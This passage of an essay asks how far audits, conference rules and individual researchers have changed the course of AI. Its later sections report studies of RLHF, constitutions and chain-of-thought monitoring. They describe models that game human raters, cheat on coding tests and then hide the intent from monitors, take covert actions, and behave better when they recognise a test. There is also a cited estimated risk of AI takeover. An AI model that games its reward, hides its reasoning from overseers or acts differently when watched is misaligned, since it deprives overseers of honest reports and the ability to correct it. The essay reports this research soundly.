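The comparison has a major weakness, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Their 2018 error rates fall within the range of the named companies' rates before the audit, as we would expect if publicity had made the named companies improve and the other two had not changed. But if Amazon's error rate had been 16% in 2017, it would have improved about as much as the named companies did. Five companies is also a very small sample, and Raji and Buolamwini didn't choose the extra two at random. They picked Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*. If Kairos knew about the problem and still lagged, companies may respond much less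 to hearing about an audit than to being named in one.

Another weakness is that the error rates leave out any face the software failed to detect, so a company could have lowered its error rate a little by missing difficult faces.

The pattern of the improvements is better evidence than the comparison between companies. The biggest gains were for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, and Microsoft wrote publicly that it had changed its training data and tests to make performance more even across skin tones. This isn't conclusive either, since that group also had the most room for improvement. Still, it seems likely that the audit at least made the work happen sooner.

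The audit also gave campaigners evidence to take to governments. Buolamwini (2019) cited both studies in testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives. The AI Now Institute, which itself campaigns on these issues, has called outside audits pivotal in galvanising advocacy about harms from AI. According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, auditing grew from a research idea into a legal requirement under the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. Crediting *Gender Shades* with those laws would overstate its role, because many researchers had been developing ways to audit algorithms for almost a decade.

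It's also hard to give the outside route all the credit. *Gender Shades* was technical work, and a campaigner without the skills to build its benchmark could only have complained. But earlier auditors who kept the companies' names secret attracted less public attention, so the measurements needed publicity too.

### A conference that made authors write about harm

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, tried to change researchers' behaviour more directly. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement of the work's broader impact, good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors who thought the question didn't apply to their work could say so. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate team of ethics experts.

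*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, with a median of 138, and the shortest read "Not applicable". About 10% of papers effectively opted out, with a rate of 25% among theory papers and 2% among applications papers. Three-quarters of theory papers did not opt out, even though the organisers had said that very theoretical work didn't need a statement.

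The statements leaned positive. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times in an average statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Words like "strength" appeared about twice as often as words like "limitation". They acknowledged that this measure is crude, because an author can imply a benefit without using any of these words, for example by mentioning hospitals.

Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) read 300 statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Some authors left out negative effects, mentioned them only briefly or said there were none. Bias came up in 24% of the sample, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, and effects on jobs in only 6%.

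In a separate survey of NeurIPS authors, the vast majority said they had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. But 16% had asked someone else for help, and some who supported the requirement thought that working through the question had been the most valuable part.

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's contributors had worked mainly on that analysis. The requirement, or the contributors' own interest, led to a serious piece of work. OpenAI still went on to build larger models, which the requirement was not designed to prevent.

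In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist that included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" They said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Authors could now put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page, but authors could use it for other content.

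Neither study establishes whether the requirement changed anyone's research. The statements come from a single year, so there is no earlier set to compare them with, and most authors presumably wrote theirs after finishing the research. The requirement might have influenced what they worked on next. To find out, somebody would have to follow the same authors for a few years and compare them with similar researchers who published at conferences without the rule.

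Ashurst and colleagues blamed the thin statements partly on incentives, since the rule set no standard of quality and authors gained little by taking it seriously. Many also misunderstood its purpose. Some listed only benefits, possibly because grant applications require that. Finnemore and Sikkink thought that formal rules help a norm spread partly by making clear what counts as breaking it. The 2020 rule was hard to break except by leaving the section out. *Gender Shades* showed each company exactly how often its system was wrong and which competitors did better.

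### Adopting the words

Like many of those authors, a company can adopt the language of a norm without changing its practice. The Brown researcher complained in 2025 that AI companies claim to believe in responsible technology while lobbying against any regulatory oversight. If this is common, advocates who count safety pledges and published principles are counting the easiest concessions for a company to make.

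Finnemore and Sikkink avoided this mistake by treating the strength of a norm and people's behaviour as separate things to measure. They still took words as evidence that a norm existed. For example, the United States kept explaining why it needed land mines in South Korea, which a government that saw nothing wrong with mines would not have needed to do. Once people have accepted a norm in public, critics can also point to any gap between their words and actions. Finnemore and Sikkink cited research finding that some national leaders cared so much about their image on human rights that they changed policy significantly.

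Critics can press a company over the gap between its words and its actions only if they can see that gap. Buolamwini and Gebru could test face-analysis software because the companies sold access to it. Outsiders have a much harder time checking whether a lab ran its promised safety tests on a model it uses only internally. A company can also close the gap by changing its words, as OpenAI did when its 2026 principles left out the Charter's promise to help a careful rival. It is harder to campaign against a company that has quietly stopped repeating a promise than against one that has broken it.

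### Drawing attention to the technology

People who warn that a technology could be enormously powerful may also persuade someone to build it. OpenAI is an awkward example. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 promoted safe and beneficial AI, and Belfield listed OpenAI among the groups that the AI community set up afterward to understand and shape AI's effects on society. OpenAI launched that December as a nonprofit and later became a frontier lab. Belfield gave only the sequence, though, which doesn't prove that the conference led to OpenAI's founding. Several rich companies also already had commercial reasons to build powerful AI.

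An audit can also help the companies whose software it tests. *Gender Shades* pushed companies to make their software more accurate, and more accurate software is easier to sell, including to police forces, which some critics of face recognition don't want using it at all. People who mainly cared about bias got what they wanted, but those who wanted less surveillance may have been worse off.

The risk that a warning would encourage someone to build powerful AI was probably larger when few people took the technology seriously, because one warning could introduce an ambitious reader to the idea. In 2026, nearly all investors already know that AI might be important. Warnings can still make a particular ability sound more attractive, especially to a military, so it makes sense for advocates to be careful about which abilities they publicize.

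### Public opinion and party politics

The Brown researcher urged colleagues to call their representatives, speak at town halls, organise protests and form coalitions with local nonprofits and journalists. This assumes that advocacy can change public opinion and that companies or politicians will then respond, but both steps are uncertain. MIRI got a lot of attention in 2023, but no government halted AI development.

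The first step is especially hard to measure. Someone who became more worried about AI in 2026 may have been reacting to a campaign, to news of OpenAI's security incidents, or to a chatbot that got something badly wrong at work. Polls taken before and after a campaign can't separate these causes. A better method would be to show the campaign's message to a random half of a group and question everyone again several weeks later. Even then, people who change their survey answers may not change their votes or cancel their subscriptions.

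Public attention can also make an issue partisan. Belfield warned in 2020 that AI might become entangled with people's wider political beliefs. Experts would then find it harder to persuade officials from the other party, and a company facing a hostile government could wait for the next election. This can happen easily. Brown's essay, for example, includes the use of AI by ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, among its present harms. The complaint may be fair, but in the United States it will appeal mostly to one party's supporters.

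One answer is to stick to technical questions, such as error rates, on which officials of any party can accept the same figures. This suits Cross's conditions but leaves out much of what people disagree about, including whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. Another answer is that conflict is sometimes unavoidable. Suffragettes broke windows and went on hunger strike, and Finnemore and Sikkink thought campaigners may need to behave in ways their society considers improper, because they are trying to change its ideas of proper behaviour. Women's suffrage did eventually become uncontroversial, but the first twenty countries took 82 years to accept it, and many people who worry about AI don't think they have nearly that long.

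## How much can one researcher change the direction of a field?

Someone working inside the AI field may hope to change what the whole field builds, not only what one company does. But if somebody else would have made the same discovery a year later, the researcher has brought it forward by a year and perhaps changed nothing else.

### Discoveries that several people made

Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each worked out natural selection. Sociologists call such cases multiples. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) listed 148 of them and concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so that a discovery made only once needs special explanation (*Classics in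 Historiography of Science*). Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown when he died, and other scientists made them again.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. The need for attention leaves some room for individual influence, because a respected scientist can affect which problems others think are worth their time.

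A list of multiples also doesn't show how common they are. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviewed studies that tried to count them. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were currently working on, which suggests about 2.5% of projects end that way. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their models in a shared database before publication, so researchers can see when two teams have done the same work, which happened with 2.9% of proteins. Formal disputes over who invented something first arose for only about 0.02% of US patents.

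Clancy used these figures to estimate what happens if a researcher drops an idea. If somebody else has a 2 to 3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54 to 67%. But scientists crowd around problems that look important, and if that raises the annual chance to 10%, the chance that the idea stays unpublished falls to 12%. These estimates assume a constant annual chance, which may not hold. Clancy concluded that the core of science would probably survive the loss of any one person, but that its branches might develop differently. The ideas most easily lost are those that turn out to be important when few people expected it.

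Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, analysed over 40 million journal articles and came closer to Merton's view, finding that breakthroughs tend to arrive as multiples. They counted papers as multiples if the papers independently displaced the same older reference, meaning later authors cited the newer work instead. This is a fairly loose definition of the same discovery, since two papers can replace the same old method and lead researchers in different directions. The finding also doesn't really contradict Clancy, who expects more duplication among important discoveries.

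Periods when scientists couldn't communicate are more useful for judging direction. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the topics of papers on the two sides drifted further apart each year. Clancy also describes how Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of probability theory in Moscow. American mathematicians started from the same basic knowledge but did much less in some of the school's areas than their numbers would suggest. After the Cold War, a Soviet mathematician helped one of them, Persi Diaconis, with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. So one person with good students can affect what a country's mathematicians work on for decades.

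Multiple discovery is good evidence that somebody would eventually have found most big, visible ideas. It is much weaker evidence about which approach people would have developed first, or when. A delay too short to interest a historian of science may matter a great deal to people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

### When a leading scientist dies

We can't rerun history without Kolmogorov, but some economists have tried something similar with less famous scientists by studying what happens when a star dies suddenly. Scientists choose their collaborators, so simply comparing people who work with a star to those who don't would confuse the star's influence with their choice of colleagues. A sudden death removes the star for reasons unrelated to the research.

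*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly, at 67 or younger, while still doing research. These scientists had 5,267 co-authors on the faculties of US medical schools. The economists matched nearly all of them, by career stage and publication rate, to colleagues of living stars. They weighted each paper by how often other papers cited its journal.

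After the star died, the co-authors' output fell by 8% relative to the comparison group, or by 5% if papers written with the star are excluded. The decline took three or four years to become clear and showed no sign of reversing. Co-authors whose star had ties to funding panels didn't lose the most, as they should have if stars had mainly helped colleagues through their connections. Azoulay and colleagues found larger losses among people working on topics close to the star's, although this difference was only just statistically significant. They thought the co-authors had lost a source of ideas.

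That study measures how much people published, and it leaves out everyone who never worked with the star. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looks at who published in a star's area after the star died. The title comes from a remark attributed to the physicist Max Planck, that new ideas win when their opponents die.

This time the sample included 452 stars who had died, some of whose deaths colleagues could have expected. For each paper a star had published as senior author in the last five years of life, the economists used a search tool to find other papers on the same subject, and called each group of papers a subfield. They compared these 3,076 subfields with 31,142 subfields of stars who were still alive.

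After a star researcher died, papers by the star's collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Total output in the subfield rose by about 5%, which was too small to distinguish confidently from no change. The collaborators' decline looks much larger than in the earlier study because this study counts only papers in the star's subfields, and some collaborators presumably moved to other subjects.

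Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They tended to work on its usual questions but cite research from elsewhere. The number of their papers that ended up among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number of their least-cited papers didn't increase. The newcomers didn't publish more in total, so they had shifted effort from other subjects.

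The star scientists seem to have kept newcomers away, but probably not on purpose. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on a government funding panel, and only three had edited a journal. Newcomers arrived mainly after the deaths of the most-cited stars, which suggests that outsiders had been reluctant to compete with someone so eminent. More tentative evidence suggests that fewer newcomers came where the star's collaborators sat on funding panels.

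So a leading scientist can affect the direction of a subject simply by being there, and can keep some good ideas out. But these subjects were tiny, with an average of about 76 papers per subfield at the time of the death, while thousands of people work on neural networks. The stars were also roughly the top 5% of their profession, so the results are weak evidence about what an ordinary recruit could do. Both studies measure the effect of losing someone whose best-known ideas were already in print, which is very different from the effect of that person never having worked in the field.

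There are other reasons to be careful about applying this to AI, since a frontier lab has both expensive equipment and customers. Azoulay and colleagues expected that where research needs expensive equipment, insiders who control it would be more likely to take over. They checked this as well as they could by looking separately at subfields heavy in clinical trials, and found effects of a similar size, but the sample was small. They also thought it was an open question whether their results apply to industrial research.

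### The book that people blamed

People also tell stories about individuals who redirected the field of AI. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort patterns into two classes. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights after mistakes.

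In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what perceptrons can't do. The best-known example is a machine with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1 and no otherwise. Each weight must be above the threshold, because the machine has to answer yes when only that input is 1. The threshold can't be below zero, because the machine has to answer no when both inputs are 0. The sum of the two weights is therefore also above the threshold, so the machine wrongly answers yes when both inputs are 1. Minsky and Papert proved much more general results, including that a perceptron can't tell whether the number of active points in an image is odd unless one of its parts looks at every point.

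Researchers knew that a network with another layer between input and output could solve the two-input problem, but they had no good way to train one. Minsky and Papert guessed that extending their analysis to more layers would be unproductive. According to the popular story, their book stopped neural-network research for more than a decade.

Mikel Olazaran interviewed people from both sides for *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) and argued that the participants had partly constructed the popular story. The proofs covered a limited class of machine, and whether to keep working on larger networks was a matter of judgement. Researchers came to treat the proofs as conclusive evidence against neural networks in general, while the rival approach, programming computers to manipulate symbols, was attracting most of the money and students. Some people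 kept working on neural networks, often in other disciplines.

This fits Merton's condition about attention quite well. Minsky and Papert couldn't make multilayer networks impossible, but they could help persuade people to work on other things. How much difference they made depends on what those people would have found if they had worked on multilayer networks instead. Backpropagation, the standard way of training these networks, works backwards from the network's error to calculate how much each weight contributed. Seppo Linnainmaa published its mathematical core in 1970, and Paul Werbos described a version in 1974. Several other people, including Yann LeCun, reached it independently in the 1980s before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986.

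Backpropagation was therefore discovered independently more than once, and the gap between 1970 and 1986 suggests that a discovery can exist for years without changing a field. Researchers might have noticed it sooner in a less hostile climate. But computers in the 1970s were far too slow to train the kind of network that later impressed people, so I think the book delayed neural network research by some years and probably didn't delay useful products by many.

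### One mathematician and the British budget

James Lighthill, an expert on the movement of fluids, had even less to do with AI research. The Science Research Council, which funded university science in Britain, asked him to assess the field and published his report in 1973. Lighthill saw value in automating particular industrial tasks and in using computers to study the brain. He was much harsher about the work meant to connect the two, which included building general-purpose robots.

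One of Lighthill's main objections was combinatorial explosion. A program that considers ten options at each of ten steps has to search ten billion sequences, and each further step multiplies the number by ten. Methods that worked on toy problems could therefore fail on real ones. He was largely right about this, given the computers and methods of the time.

British funding for AI shrank after Lighthill's report, and research continued mainly at a few universities. Lighthill seems to have helped cause this with a single document, without building anything, but he depended on the council, which had chosen him and could have ignored him. The historian Jon Agar found in *What Is Science For?* (2020) that the council had also steered Lighthill beforehand, although his report appeared independent. Some of the influence that people attribute to Lighthill therefore belongs to officials who may already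 have had doubts about AI.

American funding also became harder to get in the early 1970s, partly because Congress wanted military research money to serve direct military purposes. This suggests that British researchers might have faced some cuts even without Lighthill, though perhaps later or smaller ones. The British government put substantial money back into computing research in 1983, through the Alvey Programme, after Japan announced a large computing project.

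The cuts also led researchers to move. Hinton, who had studied for his doctorate at Edinburgh, had trouble finding funding in Britain and went to the United States. Lighthill probably had a large effect on where AI research happened in the 1970s, but it is hard to find a technical approach that went undeveloped because of him.

### Three people who kept going

Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio are the strongest example of individuals changing the direction of AI. By 1989, LeCun was at Bell Labs training neural networks to read handwritten digits. Many machine-learning researchers later preferred other methods, which were easier to analyse and often worked better on small datasets. The three kept working on neural networks, with help from a fairly small Canadian research programme that Hinton led from 2004.

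In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered the ImageNet competition, in which programs had to identify what was in a photograph. The right answer was missing from their network's top five guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. Computer-vision researchers switched to neural networks within a few years.

The winning network was recognisably a descendant of LeCun's, but it had about 60 million adjustable weights, roughly a thousand times as many as a well-known network he published in 1998. The team trained it in five or six days on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics processors made for video games. LeCun had neither the photographs nor the processors in the 1980s.

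Other researchers were also close to this result. In Switzerland, Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group had trained similar networks on graphics processors and won a contest for recognising traffic signs in 2011. If Hinton's team had not competed in 2012, somebody else would probably have produced a comparable result within a few years. So although the winning entry had an enormous effect on the field, its counterfactual effect was fairly small.

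The effect of keeping neural network research going is harder to dismiss. Before 2012, neural networks were close to Clancy's fragile kind of idea, important in retrospect but unfashionable at the time. If all the groups had given up in the 1990s, the processors would still have been built, but fewer people would have known how to use them. I suspect this would have delayed the field by several years, though nobody can check. Because several groups persisted independently, perhaps a few dozen people share the credit for avoiding that delay.

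Hinton also influenced the field through his students, including Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied how stars affect fellow faculty members, so their estimate mostly leaves out influence through students. This influence can also continue after the teacher's own views change, as may have happened with Hinton, who later warned publicly about AI.

### People or hardware?

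The computer scientist Sara Hooker gives less credit to persistence. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), she argued that an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software people already have, rather than because it is better than its rivals. In her account, neural networks were held back for decades because they need many simple calculations done at the same time, which ordinary processors did badly. Graphics processors did this well, although they had been designed for something else. Hooker compared a 2012 Google project, which used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, with one a year later that did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

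Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built around human knowledge of the problem. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He said researchers keep adding that knowledge because it helps in the short term and is satisfying. If Sutton is right, a brilliant researcher who spends a career on a hand-designed system has probably changed very little, because general methods will overtake it as computing gets cheaper.

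Hinton's later career is some evidence for their side. In 2017, when he was among the most famous people in AI, he and two colleagues proposed capsule networks, which were meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together. They attracted a lot of attention but didn't replace the standard designs. Hooker mentions them as an example of an idea that runs badly on existing chips. They may have failed for other reasons too, since most new designs don't catch on. Still, the episode suggests that reputation alone isn't enough to redirect the field.

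But hardware and data also depend on people's choices. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues built ImageNet when most researchers were concentrating on better algorithms, and managers at Nvidia decided to make graphics processors easier to program for purposes other than graphics. It would be odd to credit Hinton's work to an individual but treat Li's dataset as the product of an impersonal force. Sutton's argument also works best over decades. It can explain why methods that use more computing power tended to win, but not why neural networks beat the alternatives in 2012 instead of 2008 or 2018.

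| Episode | What individuals plausibly changed | What else was at work |
|---|---|---|
| *Perceptrons* | How many people studied neural networks in the 1970s | Slow computers, money for symbolic AI |
| Lighthill report | Where AI research happened, and British budgets | The council's own doubts, real limits of the methods |
| 2012 revival | How soon neural networks took over, and who knew how to use them | Graphics processors, ImageNet, other groups close behind |

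Expensive hardware may give a few people more influence now than Hinton had in 2012, when a student could afford the two graphics processors his team used. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Those figures describe companies rather than individuals, but someone in each company has to decide which experiments get the computing power. A researcher who makes that decision, or persuades the person who does, can have an idea tested at a scale that almost no university could afford.

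If one lab turns down an approach that obviously makes models more capable, another lab will probably try it, because so many skilled people are now looking for such approaches. A researcher who wants to change what would otherwise happen might do better to work on a problem that few others are studying, as AI safety was for much of the field's history. But ideas are often neglected because they don't work, and researchers took several decades to show that neural networks did.

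## What have safety researchers changed by technical work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best test of how much a safety researcher can change. Its developers meant it as safety research, and nearly every chatbot company now uses it or a similar method. One of its developers has written about how much difference he thinks he made.

### Training a model on people's preferences

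It is hard to write a rule for "give a helpful answer", but people can usually say which of two answers they like better. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip looked closer to the goal. They trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each clip a score, and the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

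P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model gives two attempts equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one, and a lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring attempt to 73%. When the person's choice differs from the prediction, training adjusts both scores. The simulated robot then practises by trial and error to earn high scores, without a person watching every attempt. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

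The team also found that the method could fail. A robot meant to grasp a ball instead learned to hold its hand between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people judging the clips.

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it might answer a question with a list of similar questions. About 40 contractors wrote good answers for it to imitate, then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, then trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. Because this training can produce strange text that happens to score well, the team subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's word choices moved away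 from those of the imitation-trained version.

Raters preferred answers from the resulting InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often on tasks where the answer should have come from a supplied text. But it showed no clear improvement on tests of social bias, and because it was better at doing what people asked, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when a user explicitly requested it.

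Christiano built on earlier work, and several people at OpenAI turned his version into a product. AI Engineer's *post training* traces the idea back at least to 2008, when W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone trained a program called TAMER on people's scalar ratings of its behaviour. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) writes that he considered using artificial feedback in the first experiment, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. Geoffrey Irving built a larger team to work on language models in 2018, and Ryan Lowe later led the effort to put the results into production.

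### Safer, or easier to sell?

Christiano wrote his essay in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, to answer people who thought RLHF had done more harm than good. He defended the work mostly by arguing that researchers have to try the simple solution before they can study how it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components. He said that before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong afterwards.

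The argument against RLHF is that it made models useful enough to sell, and sales paid for more powerful models. *Lecture 1* of Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book course credits the method with giving ChatGPT direct, conversational answers and making it something people could use every day. Christiano replied that imitation would have worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He made what he called a "wildly" uncertain guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that time, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

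Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this was far too low. He estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that at least half of its impact came from RLHF. Christiano called the figure unreasonable until it became clear that Habryka was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Both found an increase of 2 to 5% plausible. Christiano then guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money went more directly into building AGI than most AI investment did, and partly because ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

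So the two men were arguing about weeks or a few months, and neither had a model that could settle the question. They still disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought people were impressed mostly because they hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and because ChatGPT was free and easy to try. OpenAI had recently released two similar models, one trained to imitate its own best-rated answers and the other trained with full RLHF, and he had seen only modest differences between them. Other commenters pointed out that the second model might also have had different pretraining data.

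Another case was Bing's chatbot, which threatened and insulted some users after Microsoft released it in February 2023. Another writer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka relied on that guess to conclude that RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. One commenter thought Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not. Another suggestion was that RLHF may add little to a model's good answers but prevent many of its bad ones. That seems the most likely explanation, and it would make RLHF more commercially important than average quality scores suggest, because a company worries about its chatbot's worst answers.

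Christiano's main defence was that somebody else would have developed RLHF, but this reduces the benefits along with the harms, as he partly accepted. The early start gave researchers time to work on the next, harder methods, though he conceded that most of these hadn't worked well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected debate and similar techniques to become interesting with models about a hundredth as large as they turned out to need. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches better suited to small models. He thought a stronger complaint was that people worried about safety had helped to train large language models at all.

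In three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano was pessimistic about present methods. According to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thought none of the available fixes was dependable yet, and that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would carry roughly a 50% chance of AI systems taking over. He was speaking for himself, not for the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he had joined two months earlier.

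Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that better graders and fixes for cheating should help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he wants labs to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the world Christiano described was remarkably close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016, except for the timing (*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

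Christiano wasn't quite saying that RLHF was a mistake. He had expected from the start that simple versions would run into trouble, because judging the consequences of an action is hard. Developers now also train models on mathematics and code that a program can mark, so not all of the cheating comes from human ratings. But in 2023 he hoped that practical experience with the basic method would make the harder problems tractable. Nearly four years later, he was asking companies to slow down because it hadn't done so yet.

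### Writing down how a model should behave

Any company that uses RLHF has to write instructions telling raters what counts as a good answer. Safety researchers turned these instructions into public documents and began training models directly on them.

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described the first version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They asked a model to answer harmful requests, criticise each answer using a principle from a short list, and rewrite it. They trained the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compared pairs of answers against the principles, and the researchers used its choices instead of human judgements of harmfulness to train the reward model. People still judged helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful and less evasive than one trained with ordinary RLHF.

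Anthropic's constitution has since grown from a list of principles into a long essay. The philosopher Amanda Askell was the main author of the version published in January 2026, and Joe Carlsmith, who had joined Anthropic to do this work, wrote large parts of it. It mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, and it includes a small number of absolute prohibitions. Anthropic uses Claude to turn the document into training material, including rankings of possible answers and conversations in which the constitution is relevant.

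OpenAI published its equivalent, the Model Spec, in May 2024. It reads more like a rulebook and sets out whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a business using its models and the person typing disagree. In a technique called deliberative alignment, OpenAI shows a model the relevant safety rules while it works through example requests, then trains it to produce the same reasoning and answers without seeing the rules. A second model, which can see the rules, grades the first model's answers in further training.

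The most encouraging evidence for this kind of training came in September 2025 from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tested models for covert actions such as hiding information from the person in charge. Deliberative alignment with a set of rules against scheming cut the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced bad behaviour, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use.

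Anthropic's recent models have the same problem. Their automated misalignment scores (lower is better) were 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on an article by Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan. The larger models did better, but Kaplan warned that they were also more aware of being evaluated. The scores also can't show what the constitution contributed, because the models differ in size. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model twice, using a different document each time.

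Somebody would surely have written documents like these without Askell or Carlsmith. DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow on 23 written rules in 2022, and OpenAI arrived at the Model Spec on its own. But there is much less reason to think the content would have been the same. Labs tend to adopt a better training method no matter who invents it, whereas two quite different characters can sell equally well, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents suggest. So the person who writes a constitution may have an unusually large counterfactual effect on how a model is meant to behave. It is much less certain how far the model will comply when it could gain by disobeying and doesn't suspect a test.

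### Reading what a model writes to itself

Since late 2024, leading models have written a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. If a model plans to cheat, someone who reads its chain of thought may notice. Chain-of-thought monitorability is the extent to which an observer can detect what a model is doing by reading this reasoning.

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a weaker model to monitor the reasoning of a model that was learning to write code. The coding model sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and it often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to. A monitor that read this reasoning caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions. But when the team penalised the coding model for writing down bad intentions, it kept cheating and stopped mentioning it.

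In July 2025 about 40 researchers, from competing companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well as from Apollo Research, METR and the British government's AI institute, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that on hard enough problems a model has to use its written chain of thought as working memory, so some of its reasoning has to appear there. They called this opportunity to monitor models fragile, because more reinforcement learning could push the text away from readable English, training models to produce reasoning that looks acceptable could teach them to hide bad reasoning, and new designs might not reason in words at all. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

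OpenAI had already said in September 2024, when it released its first reasoning model, that it wanted to avoid training the raw chain of thought for good behaviour so that it could monitor the model's reasoning. In December 2025 it published a set of tests for monitorability and found that models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. No single author made the difference, and any developer reading its model's reasoning would have noticed how informative it was. The joint paper probably mattered more as a norm, because researchers at several rival companies could cite it when a colleague suggested training on the chain of thought. A company that gives up a training method to keep its models monitorable has less to lose if its competitors give it up too.

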